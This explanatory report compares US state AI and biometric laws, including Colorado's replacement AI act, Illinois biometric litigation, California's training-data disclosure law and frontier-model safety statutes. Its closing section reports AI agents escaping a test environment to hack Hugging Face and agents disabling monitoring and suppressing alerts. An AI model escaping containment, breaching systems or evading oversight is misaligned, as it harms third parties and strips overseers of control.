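The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences an important decision. The table compares it with the 2024 act.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None, though existing discrimination laws apply |
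| Impact assessments | Every year and after substantial changes | None, but companies must keep compliance records for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Main reasons, AI's role, types and sources of data | Description of the decision and the software's role within 30 days, with more on request |
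| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | "Meaningful human review" if commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the AG | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation, under the consumer protection act | Same |
| Chance to fix violations | Defense for companies that find and fix their own | 60 days after notice, until 2030 |
| Enforcer | AG only | AG only |

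The new law has much weaker duties on discrimination. A company can comply with it and still use biased software, although a victim could sue under other laws. The new law also no longer covers legal services, and it exempts hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law from most of its rules, except when they make employment decisions. Companies can also refuse human review more easily, because they can now argue that it costs too much.

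Other duties became clearer. The old act set no deadline for explaining an adverse decision and did not define human review. Under the new law, the reviewer must have training, look at the relevant evidence, have the authority to overturn the decision, and not simply defer to the software. The new law also defines the technology more broadly in one respect, covering software that processes personal data and produces a score or recommendation, whether or not it counts as AI. An employer could not avoid the law by arguing that its program only applies fixed rules.

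One definition became harder for the state to meet, because an AI system's output must now actually affect the decision. Under the old act, it only had to be capable of changing it. The new law counts ranking and scoring as affecting a decision, and it lets the attorney general write rules about when to presume an effect. These provisions could spare Colorado some of the trouble New York City has had with employers who decide for themselves that its law doesn't cover them.

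### Is the new law easier to enforce?

The new law is probably easier to enforce, mainly because the state has to prove less. Under the original act, the attorney general would have needed to show that a company had ignored a foreseeable risk of bias, probably with expert witnesses, and would often have had to overcome a presumption in the company's favor. To win a case about a missing notice, the office only needs to show that software influenced a decision and that the person received no explanation within 30 days, which a small team can do. But the new law did not solve the problem of detecting violations, which New York City also faced.

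Weiser's office also lost the companies' reports of discrimination and their impact assessments as sources of information. It still has the general investigative powers of consumer protection law and can ask for the records that companies must keep.

The cure period will slow cases down, though it is more flexible than the one in Texas's AI act. The attorney general decides whether a company can cure a violation, and can skip the 60 days if the violation was knowing or repeated. The office must tell legislators each year how many cases it filed, how many cure periods it offered and how many companies failed to use them. These figures could show whether the office is getting violations fixed quietly or doing nothing. However, the reporting rule expires with the cure period on January 1, 2030, so legislators will receive only two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029.

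The most important change may be to private lawsuits. A rejected applicant can now ask for the name of the software, its developer and the kinds of personal data behind the decision, which would help a lawyer bring a case under Colorado's existing discrimination law. The new law states that developers and deployers can both be liable in such cases, each according to its share of the fault. It also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. These provisions could make private discrimination suits a bigger threat than the notice rules, but only if applicants ask for the information and can find a lawyer.

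### The rules for 2027

Attorney General Weiser has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on notices, corrections and human review. His office published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) gives the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections. Weiser's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw points out that such a statement would not bind the office later. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. It also wants the rules to define "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected problems, which would limit the attorney general's power to skip the cure period. EPIC, a privacy nonprofit, and two other advocacy groups asked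 for stronger rules.

In late November, when no final rules were publicly known, Zweifel-Keegan still described January 1 as the law's start date, but enforcement could begin later. The April order also applies to laws that amend the 2024 act, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that it was still suspending enforcement in October. Nobody appears to have filed a separate lawsuit against the replacement. With the order in place, funding for less than one half-time lawyer, and a promise of leniency, a year without cases in 2027 would be weak evidence that Colorado does not intend to enforce its new law.

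### Was the 2024 act symbolic?

Polis's decision to sign the act does look like a gesture. He hoped it would start a national conversation and relied on legislators to change it before anyone had to obey it. The same isn't true of Rodriguez, who spent two years negotiating over the act when he could have taken credit for it and moved on.

The strongest evidence that the act was more than symbolic is that companies lobbied against it for two years and went to federal court over it, which few would do about a law they could safely ignore. But large companies often obey laws even when the chance of a penalty is small, because their lawyers and customers expect it, so their opposition mainly shows that compliance would have been expensive. They also had reason to worry about other states, several of which had used Colorado's framework in their own bills. The act's enforcement plan was also weak,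 with no new money, no private lawsuits and an attorney general who considered much of the act unworkable. The act would probably have changed what companies did but produced few cases.

The long delay between signing and enforcement, which was meant to let companies prepare, also gave opponents time to organize. Nobody has much reason to repeal a law that demands little, such as the Illinois interview law, which is still law.

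In Virginia, the governor stopped a similar bill, HB 2094, with a single veto in 2025. Polis signed Colorado's bill despite his doubts, and residents will at least get the notices and human review that remained after two years of bargaining.

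## Can a law matter if the state does not enforce it?

Colorado's attorney general may bring few cases under the state's replacement law. Companies might still change their behavior if rejected applicants sue them, if a later attorney general takes an interest in the law, or if their lawyers tell them to comply. Most AI statutes are too new to show how often this happens. State laws on face and fingerprint data are older, and they cover face recognition, one of the first uses of AI to reach consumers.

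### Three laws on face and fingerprint data

Illinois, Texas and Washington each have a law on biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify a person. All three limit what a company can do with such data without telling people or getting their consent, but they differ most in who can sue.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2008 | 2001, re-enacted in 2009 | 2017 |
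| Who can sue | People whose data a company mishandled | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Cost of a violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Up to $25,000 | Penalties under the consumer protection law |
| Lawsuits | About two a year through 2016, 427 in 2024 | First in 2022 | Not known |
| Largest settlement | $650 million, Facebook | $1.4 billion, Meta | Not known |

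Legislators passed the Texas law in 2001 and moved it to its present place in the state's business code in 2009. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates the law to 2001, while Hunton, a law firm, dates it to 2009.

Washington's law is the weakest of the three. It does not cover data that a company extracts from photographs, so it would not have applied to the Facebook feature behind the two largest settlements. In 2023 Washington passed a health privacy law that also protects biometric data and, unlike the earlier law, lets consumers sue.

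### How the Illinois lawsuits multiplied

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to tell people what data they are collecting, why and for how long, and to get their written consent (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, 2025). A person who wins a case receives the fixed sum in the table, or actual damages if those are higher, plus legal fees.

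For years, hardly anyone sued under the law. *DMCAR Trend #4* (Maatman and Riley, 2026), from the defense law firm Duane Morris, reports about two suits a year from 2008 through 2016. Legal Newsline, using the firm's figures, reports 57 for 2017. In January 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a case about an amusement park that had taken a 14-year-old boy's fingerprint for a season pass. The court ruled that he did not need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Fensom and colleagues found that filings in federal court rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020.

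The law's right to sue apparently did little to change the conduct of White Castle, a fast-food chain, until lawyers began using it. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2023), employees said that the company had required them since 2004 to scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use company computers. It began asking for their consent in 2018, ten years after the law took effect. The only obvious change in the meantime was that people had started suing other employers.

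Those lawyers mostly sued employers. Of the 909 federal cases that Fensom and colleagues examined, 52 percent involved fingerprints and 44 percent were against companies in manufacturing or retail. A case about a factory's fingerprint time clock is easy to prove, since every worker uses the clock and the company either has signed consent forms or doesn't. Private enforcement of an AI statute would probably also concentrate on the duties that are easiest to prove for a large group, whether or not those duties matter most.

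### From $9.5 million to $17 billion

White Castle's employees sued, and in February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a new claim arises with every scan. The class might include 9,500 current and former employees. At one violation per person, the company would owe $9.5 million if it had been negligent and $47.5 million if it had been reckless. White Castle estimated that counting every scan could bring the total above $17 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

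At $1,000 each, $17 billion is 17 million violations, or about 1,800 per employee. The same court had just decided that people can sue over violations from the previous five years. Someone who works 250 days a year for five years works 1,250 shifts, so White Castle's figure implies 1.4 scans per employee per shift. That is plausible for full-time staff, though many fast-food workers leave long before five years.

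Inside Class Actions (2023) points out that the ruling left trial judges free to award less. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million, close to the total for one negligent violation per person. But a defendant facing even a small chance of owing billions has a strong reason to settle. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Cases Jump 65% After Seminal Ruling* (2023) found 122 new suits in the state's courts in the two months after *Cothron*, up from 74 in the two months before. The rise over the whole year was smaller, from 362 suits in 2022 to 417 in 2023 by Maatman and Riley's count.

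In August 2024 Illinois changed its biometric privacy law so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. Maatman and Riley count 427 suits in 2024 and 150 in 2025, a fall of 65 percent. *Mary Smigielski Speaks With Lexology for Article About Decline in BIPA Lawsuits* (Lewis Brisbois, 2025) cites a separate estimate of 59 percent. The fall was too sudden to have come mainly from employers finally collecting consent forms, though that may explain some of it. Maatman and Riley think lawyers moved to laws that pay better, such as California's 1967 wiretapping statute, which offers $5,000 per violation and is now used against companies that track website visitors.

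The change also reduced the value of older cases. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the new limit applies to suits already pending when it became law, as Inside Privacy reports. The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the size of the damages, not companies' duties, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Illinois state courts, where many of the cases start, do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

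The main settlements were still large. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to Illinois users over software that recognized faces in their photos, and about 1.6 million people claimed a share. Google paid $100 million over a similar feature. A jury ordered the railroad BNSF to pay $228 million for scanning truck drivers' fingerprints, and the company settled for $75 million after the judge threw out the damages. Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from pictures on the internet, could not afford a large payment and gave the plaintiff class a stake in the company.

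### Private suits under newer AI laws

The Illinois biometric law has also let job applicants sue over video interviews, although the state's video interview law gives them no express right to sue. In 2022 applicants used the biometric law to sue HireVue, whose software analyzed recorded job interviews, and in 2024 a federal judge let claims against the company go ahead. The biometric law was older, with fixed damages and case law that lawyers already understood, so they had little reason to test whether the interview law could support a case.

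California's companion chatbot law is the AI-specific statute closest to the Illinois model. Injured users can recover at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The law has been in force for only eleven months. The best-known private chatbot case, the 2024 wrongful death suit against Character.AI, began before the statute existed and relied on general law.

The chatbot law leaves open whether a person can recover damages for each violation or only once, a question *Cothron* answered for Illinois. Suppose a teenager uses a chatbot for three hours a day on 300 days and never sees the required three-hourly reminder to take a break. If each missing reminder is a violation, the teenager could claim $300,000, and 10,000 such users could claim $3 billion. If the law allows one recovery per person, the totals are $1,000 and $10 million. The difference could affect whether a lawyer takes the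 first case.

The requirement of an injury matters at least as much. Illinois cases multiplied after the court excused plaintiffs from showing harm, but the California statute requires an injury caused by the violation. A family whose child became seriously ill could meet this test if it showed that a missing reminder or warning contributed. Teenagers who simply never received the reminders would have more trouble. The law will therefore probably produce a few tragic cases rather than hundreds of routine ones, and families in those cases will usually have negligence and product liability claims as well.

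### The Texas law nobody used

Texas's biometric law had an enforcer and a heavy penalty, but the state did not sue anyone under it until February 2022, when Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. The case was about "tag suggestions," a feature that proposed names for the faces in uploaded photos. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion. The Attorney General called this the largest settlement any state had won on its own, and The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that Meta is paying it over five years.

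Before the suit, the law looked symbolic by any reasonable test. It had gone 13 years without a case since 2009, which is strong evidence that cases came no more often than roughly once every four years. That inference was correct, but it would have misled a company that relied on it, because one case led to a $1.4 billion settlement, or about $108 million a year over the same period. At $25,000 per violation, the state needed only 56,000 violations to justify that sum, and it accused Meta of capturing the data of millions of Texans.

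Three things had changed by 2022. The most important was probably the Illinois case, in which users had sued over the same feature. A judge approved their $650 million settlement in 2021, as ABC News' *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit* notes. Private lawyers had spent years establishing how the feature worked and what a claim about it was worth. Texas also hired outside lawyers, including the firm of Ashley Keller, who now represents the state against OpenAI. Finally, the attorney general's office had become more interested in privacy. George and Newman (2024), lawyers at Haynes Boone, read the Texas settlement as a sign of more privacy enforcement to come and note that the suit also included claims under the state's consumer protection law.

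In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the money was for the face and voice data.

The Texas example overstates how often unenforced laws end up being used, because people write about the old laws a state eventually used and forget the others. California's bot-disclosure law is more than seven years old and has no well-known case. The Texas law also had features that many AI statutes lack. It named an enforcer, set a large penalty and required something easy to check, and one company had done the same thing to millions of people. New York's pricing law comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Election deepfake laws do not, since most breaches involve a single ad and few people will want to fight over it years later. Illinois's interview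 law could not be used this way unless the legislature added a penalty.

Late enforcement also does little for the people affected at the time. Facebook had announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system, so the Texas suit mostly punished past conduct. The money from that suit goes to the state, whereas Illinois users received several hundred dollars each.

### Did companies publish their training data summaries?

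California's AB 2013 is a test of whether companies comply with a law when no one has been punished for breaking it. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, covers any generative AI system released to Californians since 2022, and sets no penalty of its own. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists twelve things developers must disclose about their training data, including its sources, size and contents, whether they bought or licensed it, and when they collected it and first used it.

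The largest developers published summaries. Davis+Gilbert's *AI Legal Updates* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those that met the deadline. xAI also posted a summary while suing to block the law. Some smaller companies followed, including the writing-tool maker QuillBot, whose help page *AI Models and Training Data* cites the California statute.

Nobody has measured compliance more broadly. The law may apply to thousands of developers, because it has no exemption for small companies and covers anyone who substantially modifies a model for public use. Developers can post the documentation anywhere on their websites, so anyone checking compliance has to search each site, as the Cornell students did in New York City. Even the best-known developers' documentation is easy to miss. Goodwin wrote in mid-January that it had seen nothing from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic,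 although Google had posted its documentation.

The summaries contain little. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's products in under 300 words. It names no dataset and no owner, and it gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens," the small pieces of text or other data that models process. It says OpenAI first used its datasets in 2021, but the company had trained an earlier model, GPT-3, by 2020, so the date can be right only if it refers to the systems the law covers. Google's statement covers everything from advertising to its Gemini chatbot. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* finds Anthropic's the most detailed of the three because it goes through the required items and describes some of the company's methods, but concludes that none is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

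The vagueness comes partly from the statute. In committee, legislators changed the required "description" of the datasets to a "high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets. They later allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range. OpenAI can therefore argue that it has complied, and a court would have to decide whether a summary that names no source satisfies a law that requires "sources or owners."

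### What made them publish?

The titles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents cite the section of California law that requires them, which is very direct evidence that the law had an effect. The main alternative explanation is the European Union's AI Act, which also requires summaries of training data. That requirement had applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and fines under the Act can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide revenue. But *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search that found only five of the European summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider, although several of the biggest companies were meeting California's deadline in the same weeks.

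This does not mean that California's law is stronger. European officials could not impose fines until August 2026, so companies could safely wait. The European template is six pages long and asks for details about data sources that the California summaries omit, whereas a company in California could remove the legal risk with a few paragraphs. This suggests that companies will obey a law without any enforcement cases if obeying takes little effort.

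Publicity seems to explain less. Developers had already been describing their data in general terms without being legally required to. OpenAI's technical document for GPT-5, from August 2025, listed nearly the same broad sources as the summary the company later wrote for California. The law led OpenAI to add a few facts, such as the dates, and a statement about copyrighted material that lawyers might otherwise have advised against, but not to disclose anything it had been keeping secret.

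Lawsuits pushed companies toward saying less. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Breaking AB 2013 carries a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law. A developer that named a pirated dataset to avoid that penalty would risk a larger copyright claim. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* makes this argument and adds that developers may rationally choose to break a disclosure law for the same reason. The evidence so far suggests a safer option, which is to publish a disclosure that contains nothing useful for a copyright suit.

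Copyright owners have little power to demand more disclosure through AB 2013 itself. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, they would need to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is much harder than showing that a developer used their work. Even if they won, they could get only a court order or their money back.

California may yet enforce its training data disclosure law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the California Department of Justice has asked for money from the state's consumer protection penalty fund to monitor and enforce the law. If the department gets the money, some of the compliance so far will have come from companies that expected enforcement. The department is also defending the law against xAI, and after winning the first round it told reporters that it was committed to continuing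 (*xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, Insurance Journal, 2026). At the appeal hearing on November 18, a judge asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand such information would end. The answer will affect how much detail officials are willing to ask for.

### Changes to products

A company that writes a summary has not necessarily changed anything else. The biometric laws offer some evidence of deeper changes. In 2018 Google released a feature that matched users' selfies to faces in famous paintings, but kept it from people in Illinois and Texas. Texas had not yet sued anyone under its law. Illinois cases may have made Google cautious about similar laws elsewhere, so this is evidence that an unused law can matter when another state's similar law is in use.

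The law's effect is easier to see in Clearview's case because the terms are in a settlement. To settle a suit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under the Illinois law, the company agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the country. A private suit under one state's law therefore changed a national product without any Illinois official bringing a case.

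Facebook's decision to drop face recognition is harder to attribute. It came months after the $650 million settlement, but the company had also faced years of bad publicity and regulators' questions in several countries.

Chatbot companies have the same mixture of reasons to protect teenagers. By the time California's chatbot law took effect, they already faced lawsuits by parents, investigations by attorneys general and heavy press coverage, any of which could have prompted a new age check or crisis message. The three-hour reminder is a better test of the law's effect because no general law requires it. If an operator shows it to minors in California but not in states without such a rule, the statute is almost certainly the reason.

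### Could an unenforced law do harm?

Murray Edelman's theory predicts that a symbolic law will calm the public and leave the regulated industry alone. A related worry is that such a law will take the place of a better one. California is a reasonable place to look for this effect because AB 2013 disappointed the people who most wanted it, including artists trying to find out whether a model was trained on their work.

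AB 2013 did not end the pressure for a stronger law. Within a year of its signing, the California legislature was considering AB 412, a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025) reports that legislators postponed the bill in July 2025, and Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) shows them considering it again in June 2026. Both articles come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the bill because, it says, the required information often does not exist. If that is right, the bill's main obstacle is practical and has little to do with complacency.

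This is a weak test of Edelman's argument, though, because he was writing about a large, unorganized public, and copyright owners have trade groups and lobbyists who read statutes closely. Job applicants are closer to the public he described, and the evidence on them is mixed. Illinois passed a symbolic interview law in 2019 and an enforceable ban on discrimination by hiring software five years later. In New York City, the responsible agency barely enforced the city's hiring law, and the council has so far responded only by ordering another study.

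Strong laws can also lose support. Illinois left the damages in its biometric law unchanged for sixteen years, then cut them within eighteen months of *Cothron*. A year after the Meta settlement, Texas legislators used the state's AI act to exempt much AI training from the biometric law. An unused law provokes little opposition, which helps it survive, but it does nothing for the people it was meant to protect.

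A disclosure law can also use up enforcement money. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* compares such laws to food labeling in the United States. In 1994 federal inspectors found that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the government later stopped checking random samples. From 1998 to 2008, the Food and Drug Administration won only two court orders over misleading labels. Shoppers kept reading labels that nobody verified. AB 2013 could have a similar result, since the state cannot verify a summary of training data without examining the data, and an office that tried would have less time for cases about chatbots that harm children.

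The harm to lawful speech is the hardest to measure, because a parody that someone decides not to post leaves no record. Large campaigns do not seem to have been deterred in 2026, when they spent heavily on AI-generated ads. But an individual who reads that posting a deepfake can lead to a lawsuit has no campaign lawyer to explain how rare such lawsuits are, and may decide not to post.

The right to sue that made the Illinois law effective is much riskier in a law about speech. A governor can promise not to enforce a law like California's AB 2839, but cannot promise that a stranger won't sue under it. The Illinois record also shows that a decade with few lawsuits does not rule out more, because lawyers may find a use for the statute later.

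## What does the record predict for frontier-model safety laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model safety laws. Only California's was in force by December 2026, and no penalty under it is publicly known. The laws cover so few companies that regulators could watch every one, which should make them easier to enforce than rules on hiring software or deepfakes. But when California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a hack by its AI agents, he relied on two older laws.

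### How the bills got weaker

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for even the cheapest covered model.

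*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate over SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it judged models by their size and ignored how people used them. He then appointed a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations described SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Goodwin (2025) also describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

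New York's law, the RAISE Act, lost much of its force after legislators passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had already agreed on changes, which she signed in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest." New York also dropped an earlier version's requirement for outside audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Illinois, which passed its law last, included that requirement.

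### What the laws require

All three laws use the same two tests of size. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, sets out what a large developer must do:

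- publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and their results
- report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt
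- regularly send the same office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about its compliance

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evades its developer's control.

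SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the law. Employees who are punished can sue. Once they show that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

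The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these duties but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers will have to register with the office every two years and pay its costs. The office can write rules and fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register. The law does not protect whistleblowers.

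Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must state whether the company has substantially complied, what it did wrong and how well its internal controls work. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audits as a significant step beyond the other two states.

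Illinois can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same maximums as New York, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the whistleblower rules start in January 2027 and the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

In California and New York, frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty sections apply only to large developers.

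### The six questions

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific? | Yes for documents and deadlines, but developers decide what their frameworks promise | Same, though frameworks must go into detail | Same as California |
| Can anyone see a breach? | A missing document, yes; a failure inside the company, rarely | Same | Auditors can look inside from 2028 |
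| Is there an enforcer with money? | Attorney general (AG), with funding requested | AG, plus an office that developers pay for | AG, funding not known |
| Does the penalty bite? | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can victims sue? | Only employees punished for speaking up | No | AG enforces |
| Does it survive in court? | No known ruling | No known ruling | No known ruling |

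The main advantage of frontier-model laws over New York City's hiring law is that regulators can identify the companies they cover. Employers decided for themselves whether the hiring law applied to them, and nobody outside could check. Few companies have both the computing power and the revenue to count as large frontier developers, and most of those are well known. New York's office will also publish a list of registered companies. Enforcement also doesn't depend on proving intent to deceive or on whether something is parody, as it often does under the election deepfake laws.

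The developers' frameworks and model reports are public, so anyone can compare what a company promised with what it published. But that won't reveal whether a company skipped a test or ignored an alarm. To find that out, an attorney general needs an employee who talks, or staff who can understand the company's technical records. California's governor asked for only two positions at the emergency office that would read the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks. Illinois is the only state that requires outside experts to look at unredacted records, and it lets the developer choose the experts.

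### Can a state hold a developer to its own framework?

In all three states, a large developer can owe a penalty for breaking its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. This is a change from earlier AI policy, but the laws set no minimum standard of safety. A California framework must cover ten topics, such as when a model counts as dangerous and how the company protects its models from theft, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one.

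Specific promises are easier to enforce, which gives a careful lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. If a company promises to delay any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, the state can prove a breach with two documents. If it promises to "consider appropriate mitigations," the state would have to show that the company considered none. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, so its attorney general could challenge a very vague framework as incomplete. California would have a weaker argument.

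A company can also change its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken the framework, release a model that the old version prohibited, publish the change three weeks later, and argue that it had followed the rules then in force. The best protection against this is probably the embarrassment of explaining in public why it loosened a safety rule just before a release.

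### How much is $1 million?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report on a securities filing. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is about 0.006 percent of that, or about eight minutes of revenue. New York's original maximum of $30 million for a repeat violation would have been about 0.18 percent.

Whether the fine deters a company depends on how much it would cost to obey the law. Publishing the results of tests a company has already run costs very little, so a $1 million fine might be enough. Delaying a model can cost far more. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in that quarter. If a new model added 10 percent to that (an invented figure), delaying its release by a week to finish a safety test would cost about $130 million. The company would save money by skipping the test, even if it were certain to pay the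 fine.

The state could seek more by counting each omission as a separate violation, though no court has decided how to count violations. Suppose a company left the same four risk ratings out of three model reports. California's maximum would be $3 million if each report is one violation and $12 million if each missing rating is one. New York's would be $7 million and $34 million, because its maximum for each violation after the first is $3 million.

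### SB 53's first year

The largest developers published frameworks. Anthropic released one written for SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Many developers already had safety policies, as legislators noted in the text of SB 53, so the frameworks are weak evidence that the law changed much. The law mainly made it costly for developers to ignore their frameworks.

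The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of doing so at least twice. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required for models with strong hacking abilities. The dispute depended on an unclear sentence in the policy, which OpenAI read as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI thought the model could not.

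The second complaint, in September, is much easier to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to rating each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the reports for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did assess the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and put Astra in its highest category for hacking. But the Midas Project says the older policy does not cover loss of control.

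OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the older policy was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer one explains how its practices meet legal requirements. This is a weak answer if OpenAI published the newer document to comply with SB 53, because the law requires OpenAI to follow that document. OpenAI may have rated the models without publishing the ratings, but it would have to explain why they were missing from reports that must summarize its assessments. California is not publicly known to have acted on either complaint.

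SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by early December, so a lack of cases proves little on its own. But the state has not acted on a public complaint that a lawyer could test by reading four documents. If it still has not acted by the end of 2027, it will be hard to attribute the inaction to a lack of evidence.

### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems. Meta blamed a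 "misconfiguration" during a test run by an outside firm, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

An autonomous cyberattack is one of the dangers that SB 53 names, yet the state concluded that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's threshold for a report, as Pho describes. The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

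1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person is hurt or killed.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

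Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face hack, and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion. That leaves the fourth situation, in which the state would have to show both deception and a higher risk of catastrophe. Some later events came closer to fitting it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Nobody outside OpenAI and the state government can say whether the company filed an incident report about these events.

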